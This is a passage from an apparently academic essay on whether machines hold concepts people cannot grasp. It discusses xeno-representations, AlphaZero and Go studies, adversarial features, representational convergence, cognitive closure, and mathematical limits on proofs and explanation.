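All these examples are about what a machine might say or draw. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask about its internal states instead. They suggest that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and call these "xeno-representations", from the Greek word for a stranger. They define three sets:

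- M contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses.
- H contains those members of M that people can adequately match with concepts of their own, such as sentiment or location.
- X = M \ H, which means everything in M that is not in H. Its members are the xeno-representations.

The definition leaves open whether X has any members. It also does not distinguish concepts that people have not yet formed from concepts that they could never form. Before anyone thought of genes, a model's representation of them would have been a xeno-representation, and it would have moved from X to H as biology advanced. Pierucci and colleagues hope that some members of X will move to H in this way.

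To show how much room there is outside H, they use an argument about the sizes of infinite sets:

1. At any moment, the activity in one part of a network is a list of numbers. Call the set of all possible lists Z.
2. Any yes-or-no distinction between states divides Z into the states that have some property and those that lack it. Each property therefore corresponds to a subset of Z, and each subset to a property.
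3. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether it is in English, mathematics or computer code. Someone could in principle put all such strings in a single numbered list, with the shortest first. So there are no more describable properties than there are whole numbers.
4. If the numbers in a state can take any value along a continuous range, Z is infinite. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. Z has at least as many members as there are whole numbers, so it has more subsets than there are whole numbers.
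5. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no finite description.

Cantor's method shows why the list of descriptions must leave out some property. We can number an endless series of different states, as we did the descriptions, and then define a new property that includes the first state exactly when the first described property leaves it out, the second state exactly when the second described property leaves it out, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state. These instructions do not add it to the list, because they rely on knowing which property each description picks out, and no description on the list can define that completely.

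The argument is sound, but it is about possible properties, almost all of which are arbitrary. The same argument shows that most sets of points on a tabletop have no finite description, and this doesn't mean that the table has ideas beyond human reach. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most subsets of Z have no meaning in the model. They count a distinction as a representation only if it reliably tracks something and plays a part in what the model computes. Only examining a trained model can settle whether it has such representations outside H.

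Properties with no finite description also cannot be examples of machine concepts that people cannot acquire, because no real network could compute them. A trained network is finite, so any distinction it makes can be described by its weights, the program that runs it and an instruction about which activity to measure. This description is finite, though it may be billions of numbers long and explain nothing to anyone.

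Pierucci and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. Real computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many states. If there are N states, there are 2ᴺ properties, and each can be described by listing the states that have it. The only remaining limit is complexity, since some properties would need more complex descriptions than people can use.

The gap is enormous even for tiny systems. Forty units that can each be on or off have about 1.1 trillion possible states. Describing a property by answering yes or no for each state, at one answer a second, would take about 35,000 years. No code could shorten most of these descriptions by much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than properties. Fewer than one property in a thousand has a description that is more than ten yes-or-no answers shorter than the full list.

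People would fail to grasp a distinction of that kind because of its length, as they may with the 262-move win, and not because of any unfamiliar concept. A machine with only forty units could not compute most such properties either, because it would not have room to store the list, but a large network can store far more than a person can.

### Finding what nobody can interpret

Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to search for members of X. Researchers would first find an internal pattern that recurs across many different inputs. They would then strengthen or replace the pattern and check that the model's behaviour changes in the same way each time. They would compare the results with those of random changes of equal size, to check that the effect is specific to the pattern, and repeat the test on new data. Finally, they would try to interpret the pattern. It would be a candidate if every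 label they tried fitted badly, or different methods suggested different labels, while the pattern and its effects stayed the same.

The procedure lets researchers identify a representation without knowing what it represents. They could give a pattern a serial number, measure it and predict what would happen if they removed it. They would understand something about the network, since they could answer what-if questions about its behaviour, but they would not understand the thing in the world that the pattern represented.

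The last step is the weakest, because a failure to interpret a pattern may be the researchers' fault. The networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed messy until someone used the right mathematical tool. Before then, their internal patterns might have passed the test, since researchers could have located them and interfered with them but failed to say what they meant. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a pattern with clear effects may later prove to have an ordinary interpretation, so passing the test makes it only a candidate. Years of failure by many groups using different methods would be stronger evidence than one team's failure, but would still not show that no person could ever form the concept.

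They argue more convincingly that researchers have found so few candidates because most methods begin with a human concept. To look for a representation of truthfulness, for instance, researchers label statements as true or false and search for a pattern that distinguishes the two. Even when a method begins without labels, researchers usually count it as successful only if people can name what it finds. It is therefore unsurprising that these methods find familiar concepts, and this is little evidence of how many others exist. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has met any aliens in so vast a universe. One answer is that people have looked mainly where they expected to find beings like themselves.

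This weakens the evidence against xeno-representations but provides no evidence for them. There is also good reason to expect much of M to lie in H, because people wrote most of the text that language models train on. Researchers can measure how far human and machine representations overlap.

Models that learn from other kinds of data may be more promising. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which record how an array of gas sensors responds to a smell over time. They also mention models that found regular units in canary songs and dolphin whistles before anyone knew what most of the units meant. But lacking a word is different from lacking a concept. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. English speakers normally use one word for both, but they can see the difference and learn the Russian words in a minute.

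Pierucci and colleagues' examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that goes somewhere unexpected, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch in a computer program and a picture whose main object turns out to be part of the background. A person would say that each involves "an expectation that someone has to revise". Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model might be tracking something more exact that this phrase only approximates. If so, the phrase would be a bridge in Cappelen and Dever's sense, and researchers could improve it by finding cases where the phrase applies but the feature doesn't respond, or the reverse.

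In another example, Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says, roughly, that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. People have no answer because they do not place the two on a common scale. A network represents both as lists of numbers, so anyone can calculate a midpoint by averaging the lists, but that midpoint may not mean anything. Pierucci and colleagues agree that it would matter only if the model used it in some stable way, and they do not report a model that does.

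Training could push machines away from human concepts. When AI agents train together and are rewarded only for succeeding as a team, they can develop signals that work very well but are hard for people to interpret. Nothing in this training favours concepts that people share. In one experiment, agents started with ordinary human language and drifted away from it as they trained on a shared task. Other work found that the signals agents use can change how they represent what they see. Still, an unreadable signal may have an ordinary meaning, as a message in cipher does, and researchers would have to decode it to find out.

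Researchers could test whether people can acquire a machine's concept by trying to teach it to them. They could show volunteers thousands of cases that activate a feature and thousands that do not, then ask them to sort new ones. If the volunteers succeeded, they would have acquired the concept, or something close to it, even if they could not explain how they sorted the cases, like the cotton buyers in Asimov's story. If they failed, the concept might be beyond them, or the teaching might have been inadequate.

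## Have people learned ideas that machines found first?

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach a machine's chess concepts to four of the best players in the world. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays better than any person. Some of its strength comes from searching through many possible moves, but some may come from ideas that no player has had.

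### Lessons from AlphaZero

Nobody knew in advance what those ideas might be, so the researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for them in four stages:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one a little stronger than the other, chose different moves. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in its training.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had also examined. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger at every step of the preferred line, or weaker at every step, and treated it as a possible concept.
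3. They checked whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions involving it. The student trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a candidate only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of those that were left.

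Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts remained. Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
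|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 (probably 16) |

The published figure for the fourth player is 7 out of 15, but 7 out of 16 fits both the stated gain of 6 percentage points and the 44% given in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

Together the players solved 13 puzzles before studying and 24 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved the average) of 0.12. But the gains and losses they list imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they report.

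The study describes no comparison group of players who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may have learned only to expect odd moves. The researchers did run a similar comparison on the student networks, and those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less than those trained on a concept. Without such a comparison for the grandmasters, nobody can tell whether they learned particular concepts or a general feel for AlphaZero's style.

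In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3, a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. A player can learn from this that the sacrifice depends on the pawn's advance, which exposes Black's king and leaves White better off. White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

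The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards. In another of the concept's puzzles, White makes an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Even Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the puzzles have in common, so the player may have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet put into words.

If the gains are real, some of what AlphaZero knew was new to these players but they could learn it. The study cannot show how much they could not learn, because the researchers discarded any concept that the student network failed to learn, and no grandmaster got to try it. The 97.6% doesn't measure this either, since the discarded candidates could include familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. To find an unteachable concept, researchers would have to keep the ones that AlphaZero demonstrably uses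 but student networks cannot learn, and let strong players work on them for years.

### Move 37

Go players have had longer to learn from machines. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that a general concept lay behind the move, and write that people have yet to understand it.

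Professionals have nevertheless become better at Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a later program that also plays better than people, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player's move loses three percentage points and scores 97 out of 100.

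The scores changed little for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first original move in a game scored about 0.6 points lower on average than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1, even though the other moves had improved by about 0.6.

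Players could have achieved some of this by memorising what the programs do, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, but moves between 21 and 50 had improved too.
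- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommended moves. Those replies had improved as well.

Memorising therefore cannot be the whole explanation. De Regt requires that someone who understands can recognise consequences without exact calculation, and a professional who finds good moves in unfamiliar positions is doing something close to that. But Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to the new programs, and they leave open whether original play caused the improvement.

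*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the fates of different groups of stones are linked in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The links became stronger, bringing human games closer to those of neural networks. But the increase began around 2008, coinciding with an earlier generation of Go programs. AlphaGo cannot have caused the early part of it, because its victory came eight years later.

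Beginners who fight over every stone produce even stronger links, so strong links alone are not a sign of skill. Mistakes are more informative. In evenly balanced positions, people make mistakes steadily more often through the late middle of the game, while the programs seem to keep making few. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still handle them less well than machines do.

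Newer programs may be able to help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now justify their actions in English. Such an explanation may not describe how the program chose, as the chatbot's account of its addition showed. A Go player can still test the explanation by changing the position so that the supposed reason for the move no longer applies, then checking whether the move stops working.

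### Patterns that nobody can see

Image classifiers, which sort photographs into kinds such as cats and dogs, also use patterns that people cannot see, unlike the stones on a Go board. Engineers discovered that a change too small for people to notice could make a classifier mistake one kind of thing for another. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and researchers tended to regard them as faults.

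Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifiers were responding to useful information. They define a feature as any number that a network could calculate from a picture. A feature is useful if it tends to be higher for cats than for dogs, or the reverse. It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the most damaging small change to every picture. Pointed ears are fairly robust, because removing them visibly alters the picture. A non-robust feature is useful in ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse it.

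They tested whether networks could learn from non-robust features alone:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked a label at random, say "cat".
2. They altered the photograph very slightly, until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat". To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They added it to a new training set with the label "cat", and did the same with the other photographs.
4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

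A person could learn nothing from the new set, because the visible animals had almost no connection with the labels. The network still classified ordinary photographs well. It must have learned from the invisible patterns, which must also occur in unaltered pictures of cats.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether such patterns are real properties of things or artefacts, meaning by-products of how people make and process the pictures. If people usually photograph cats indoors, for example, faint traces of indoor lighting would help to predict the label "cat" without being a property of cats. The experiment cannot rule this out, because its test photographs came from the same collection as the photographs that were altered, so the same artefacts could appear in both.

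Some of the patterns may be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of features people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical, reasoning that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes another group of adversarial examples, which do not exploit such features and are blind spots of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for examples with other causes.

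Even if the patterns are real, a classifier's use of them is poor evidence of understanding. If someone altered the invisible pattern in a photograph of a cat, the classifier's answer would change even though the cat would still be a cat, so the classifier gets a very simple what-if question wrong. People might also be able to understand patterns they cannot see. Ultraviolet light is invisible, but physicists measure it with instruments and understand it well.

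### Are machine and human concepts converging?

Changes that fool one classifier often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this happens because different networks learn similar non-robust features. Machines could therefore come to give the same answers as each other even where people would answer differently.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks represent things more similarly as they improve. To compare an image network with a language model, the researchers gave the image network pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the image network represented most similarly, did the same for its caption with the language model, and counted how many entries in the two lists matched. Better language models had more matches with image networks. Among 78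 image networks, the more capable ones also resembled one another more.

Huh and colleagues think this happens because pictures and captions both come from the same world, so a network that models either well must capture something of that world. They also expect that as networks take on more tasks, fewer representations will work for all of them. They named the idea after Plato, who compared people to prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. They acknowledge that different senses carry different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so networks with different sensors might never develop exactly the same representations.

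Some of the apparent agreement came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two problems:

- Larger networks describe each item with more numbers. With a limited set of items, some measures then find similarity even between unrelated networks.
- Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is higher by luck alone when there are more pairs to choose from.

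To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. This showed how high a score chance could produce. If s is the real score, t is the level that chance seldom exceeds, and 1 is a perfect match, the corrected score is

(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2 if chance can produce 0.25.

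Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image networks, using 1,024 captioned pictures. On one standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its resemblance to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure that compares lists of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Networks increasingly represent the same things as most alike, but there is little evidence that they represent them as alike to the same degree. The paper calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

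A shared list of neighbours is far from shared understanding. Two people could agree that thunder belongs with lightning even if only one of them knows that lightning causes thunder. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested the idea on networks that predict the results of actions, where agreement would be more informative about what-if questions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a correlation between networks does not establish what their internal states represent, and recommends looking at how a network uses those states in a task.

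Networks that learn from human captions and photographs might also resemble one another because they all learned from people. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned from no human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network. The game itself must have led people and AlphaZero to some of the same ideas.

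The overlap may have limits even in chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but those layers may have discarded information the network had already used, without replacing it with stranger concepts.

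Hewitt and colleagues doubt that bigger networks will close the gap between human and machine concepts. The gap may have narrowed as machines approached human ability, but the researchers expect it to widen as machines do things that people cannot. Both are possible because a machine could learn every concept people have and then learn others. People would then have to extend their own concepts to keep up.

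### Words for a machine's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. They think a new word would discourage researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches a familiar one. For instance, researchers found a unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the machine's concept might differ from what people mean by sentiment.

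Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding a list of numbers to represent it and adjusting only those numbers until requests containing the word produce the kind of answer they want. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Google's small model Gemma new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples.

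The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant, and tested each description by using it in a request in place of the word. The longer descriptions worked almost as well as the words, covering 83% of the distance on average, although Gemma had never been trained on definitions of the new words. With this test, researchers don't have to trust the model's own account of what it has learned.

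Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models, unlike people, treat it as a request for brevity.

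These models use the word "lack" strangely, but for a familiar concept, "short." A person can learn this usage in a moment, much more easily than alien content. In most of these experiments, people also chose the concept and the machine learned the word. Hewitt and colleagues did try the opposite with a word for answers that a model itself rates highly, and used it to learn the model's criteria for a good answer. Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters through examples, without coining any words.

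## Are there things no human mind could ever understand?

Chess and Go players have learned some things from machines, but no number of such successes could prove that people can learn everything. The American linguist Noam Chomsky thinks they cannot. He distinguishes between problems, which people can in principle solve, and mysteries, which the human mind is not equipped to solve. A mystery may have a natural answer that a creature with a different kind of mind might find easy.

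### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky compares the limits he expects in human understanding to those of a rat in a maze. *Cognitive Capacity*, a blog post about an interview with him, explains that rats can learn very complicated mazes for a reward, but not one that requires them to turn right at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth and so on). More practice would not help, because a rat has no concept of a prime number and no way to form one. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, report that Chomsky considers the existence of such human limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology, since the human brain evolved like any other organ.

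The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in 1983 without relying on evolution. He argued that any finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts the representations it can use, so there must be thoughts that people are "unequipped to think". Philosophers call this limitation epistemic boundedness. Fodor's premise is hard to deny, but limits on the form of our representations need not limit what they can be about. Written English uses only 26 letters, which excludes almost every mark a pen could make, yet people have used it to write about subjects as different as quarks and grief.

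The British philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for such a limit in 1989. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure is therefore relative to a type of mind, and a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, even though electrons are real.

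McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never find the answer because it could not form the idea of atoms.

McGinn believes that people are in this position with consciousness. He has no doubt that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but he argues that people cannot form a concept of that property. Introspection shows people what pain is like, but not how it depends on the brain. McGinn also gives an argument about bats, which navigate by echoes. A full theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. Anyone who understood the theory would then grasp what those experiences are like, which McGinn thinks people cannot do.

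The bat argument makes the doubtful assumption that nobody can understand how an experience depends on a brain without knowing what the experience is like. People blind from birth, for example, can learn how colour vision works. The argument also gives machines no obvious advantage. McGinn holds that, roughly, a creature can form the concept of a kind of experience only if it has such experiences itself. On this view, a machine with no experiences would be even less able than people to explain consciousness.

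### How far people resemble the rat

People can tell that the rat has reached a limit because they know the rule it is missing. But a person in the maze 40,000 years ago would probably have failed too, since nobody had yet thought of prime numbers. Their descendants later learned about primes with much the same brain.

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth at that time. The visitors observe that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds. They wrongly conclude that, unless human biology changes, people will never understand the curvature of space and time or the behaviour of particles too small to see. McGinn mentions a similar mistake by the philosopher John Locke, who thought people would never reach the true science of matter.

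These cases show that people can easily declare a limit too early. They are weaker evidence that no limit exists, because concepts that people could never form would not appear in the history of science.

In *Toward a Computational Framework for Cognitive Biology*, Fitch (2014) proposes that people have an unusual tendency to infer tree structures from sequences. According to Fitch, experiments strongly suggest that this tendency separates people from most other species. In the sentence "The rats that the cat chased were hungry", for example, "were" belongs with "rats", although "cat" is nearer. A listener has to remember the rats while processing the clause about the cat. A device with a fixed number of internal states cannot do this for sentences with arbitrarily deep nesting. It needs an extra memory that works like a stack, in which the last item added is the first removed.

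If Fitch is right, people can do a kind of computation that most animals cannot. According to the theory of computation, a machine is unlikely to have a similar advantage over people. A device that can read and rewrite an unlimited memory in any order is a universal computer, which can run any program, and nobody knows how to build anything that can compute more. A person with a pencil and enough paper can run the same programs by hand.

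Cantlon (2024) instead describes the human advantage over other primates as general, extending across many kinds of task, including basic memory for objects. An advantage that broad could be mainly one of degree, in which case the theory of computation would not rule out a mind with a similar advantage over people.

The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* mentions experiments by Moro, an Italian linguist, on languages that are "impossible" for the brain. One invented rule always put the word for "not" after the third word of a sentence, which no known language does. Volunteers could learn the rule, but a brain area important for grammar did not respond to it as it did to real grammar. They seem to have solved it as a puzzle instead. People may therefore be able to understand something with one mental faculty even when another cannot handle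 it.

### Theories that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of failure. People might be unable to find the true theory of something, or they might find it and be unable to make intuitive sense of it. McGinn claims that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but his main evidence is how baffled people feel by it, and such feelings are a poor guide to whether people can find the truth. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre of the universe, made sense to people and was false. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, although the physicist Richard Feynman thought it safe to say that nobody understood it.

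Vlerick and Boudry do not think it matters to science whether a true theory makes intuitive sense. But a machine could give people a theory that they could use and verify without understanding it at all, and they would then lack more than a feeling that it makes sense. Quantum mechanics is not really such a theory, because experienced physicists, as Boudry and colleagues point out, often know what sort of result to expect before they work it out in detail. This is close to de Regt's test for an intelligible theory. Physicists lack a picture of what is happening, but they can still say what would happen if an experiment were different. Similarly, mathematicians cannot visualise a four-dimensional cube, but they can work out that it has 16 corners.

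Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, takes a gloomier view of the history of physics. He recalls that Newton, like Huygens, found it inconceivable that bodies should attract each other across empty space. He argues that later physicists never solved this difficulty, but gave up hoping for an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories about it. De Regt could answer that scientists understand the world by having such theories. Einstein's theory of gravity also replaced attraction across empty space with the curving of space and time by mass, so that part of the mystery was not permanent.

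### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite position. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind can explain. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* quotes his view that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". His case depends partly on the theory of computation:

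1. A mind runs on a physical system, such as a brain or a machine, and a universal computer can simulate any physical system as closely as anyone likes.
2. A person with enough paper and time can carry out every step of any program.
3. A machine therefore cannot compute anything that a person could not. It can only work faster or remember more.
4. People can make up for a lack of speed or memory by using computers themselves.

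This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine could do a kind of computation that people cannot. It does not show that people could understand the result, because a person can carry out steps without understanding them. The man in Searle's Chinese Room carries out a whole program and learns no Chinese. Even critics who think the whole system understands Chinese accept that he does not. Similarly, someone who worked through a machine's program by hand might help produce an understanding of chemistry without having it herself.

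Deutsch could respond that people not only follow instructions but also invent explanations. But the argument from computation does not show that they can invent every kind of explanation. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, yet most of the programs people run on it produce no explanations. A mind's capacity to understand depends on the program it runs as well as on the machine, and people cannot replace their way of thinking as they would replace software.

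Time is also a problem. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic to choose one piece of a word. A person doing one step a second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years. Computers can take over the arithmetic, as Deutsch suggests, but then people still have not followed how the answer was reached. His word "worth" also makes his claim hard to test, because someone could always decide that whatever people failed to understand was not worth understanding.

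### Two theorems about length

Mathematicians have proved that some limits exist, and two of the results bear directly on explanation. The first is Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936, about proofs that are enormously longer than they would be in a stronger system. The usual example starts from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and a sentence about itself:

"This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

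A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the sentence had a proof that short. Someone could write the proof out and check it, which would show that the sentence is false. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its opposite.
2. So if the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof, and the sentence is true.
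3. The axioms are still strong enough to prove the sentence by brute force. The proof goes through every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirms that none of them proves it. That proof is finite, but the observable universe has no room for it.
4. Now add one more axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Steps 1 and 2 then amount to a proof, and it is short.

Gödel's theorem applies more generally, to any system of this kind and any stronger one. For any function f that a computer can calculate, some statement has a proof of length n in the stronger system, while its shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than f(n). If f(n) is 2ⁿ, for example, and the proof in the stronger system has 1,000 symbols, the shortest proof in the weaker system has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, a number with 302 digits.

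The statements need not refer to themselves. The mathematician Harvey Friedman found an example about trees, which here are branching diagrams like family trees. It says that in any long enough list of trees, where the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on, one tree must fit inside a later one. A stronger system has a short proof of this, but Peano arithmetic can prove it only with a proof longer than anyone could write down. The length of that proof is at least the number you get by starting with 1 and replacing n with 2ⁿ a thousand times. After five replacements, the number already has 19,729 digits.

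A machine that worked only in Peano arithmetic would face the same impossibly long proofs as a person. Either could shorten them by adopting a stronger axiom, and people found the axioms in these examples without a machine's help. So a proof that is too long to follow may have a short replacement that depends on a new idea. The machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shrank by more than 99% without even a new axiom.

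Some theorems remain out of reach whichever system mathematicians choose. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any statement, the maximum length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether the statement had a proof by checking every text up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement. There must therefore be fairly short statements whose shortest proofs are too long for any person or machine to read. A machine with a better memory could have an advantage over people when the shortest proof is too long for them but not for it. We cannot tell from these results how many interesting statements have such proofs.

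The second result is about descriptions instead of proofs. A string of a million 1s is long, but a very short program can print it. The shortest program that prints a list of a million coin toss results is almost certainly about as long as the list. Mathematicians define the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it, and call a string random if that program is about as long as the string. Almost all long strings are random, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

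In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin published a theorem about such strings. For any formal system that proves no falsehoods about complexity, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than L. Suppose a program goes through every possible proof in the system, stops at the first one that shows some string to have a complexity of more than 20,000 bits, and prints that string. Suppose also that the program, including the system's axioms, is 10,000 bits long. If it ever stopped, this 10,000-bit program would have printed a string that only a program of more than 20,000 bits can print. That is impossible, so the system contains no such proof.

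A machine that reasons from fixed axioms has a limit of this kind too. It can raise the limit by adding axioms, as people can, but never remove it. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that people have an advantage over machines because they can see that a system is consistent when the system cannot prove its own consistency. But people do not know that their own reasoning is consistent, and a machine can add an axiom of consistency as easily as they can.

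Chaitin's theorem implies that scientists who find no simple law behind a large enough body of data cannot, in general, prove that none exists, and neither can a machine. Even when a short program does generate the data, people may not understand it. A short program generates all the billions of entries in the chess tablebase, but players still cannot explain why a particular quiet king move by White wins.

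### Must an advanced AI be incomprehensible?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes two claims about sufficiently advanced AI. The first is that some of its decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second is that for some decisions, no human will be able to fully understand any completely accurate explanation. He calls these impossibility results, but the two claims have very different kinds of support.

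Yampolskiy's simplest example is a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that lists all the facts and weights is useless to the applicant. One that mentions only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others, which together could have changed the decision. The difficulty is real, but it is severe only because Yampolskiy demands complete accuracy. Hardly any explanation meets that standard, and an applicant can still learn that a slightly higher income would have got her the loan.

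Yampolskiy then compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information. He is right that no method can shorten every string, but the decisions of an actual AI may still be possible to shorten, and an explanation can be useful without letting the listener reconstruct the whole network. The network that adds by turning, for example, seemed impossible to explain at first but proved to have a short description.

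Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements about numbers have no proof in a given system. He matches an AI's decisions with mathematical conjectures, and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, notes that his results depend on treating an explanation as a proof. Yampolskiy allows that the matching may not preserve what the decisions are about. If it doesn't, the argument fails to show that any decision lacks an explanation. A cook could number her recipes and match them with conjectures in the same way, but this wouldn't show that any recipe is inexplicable.

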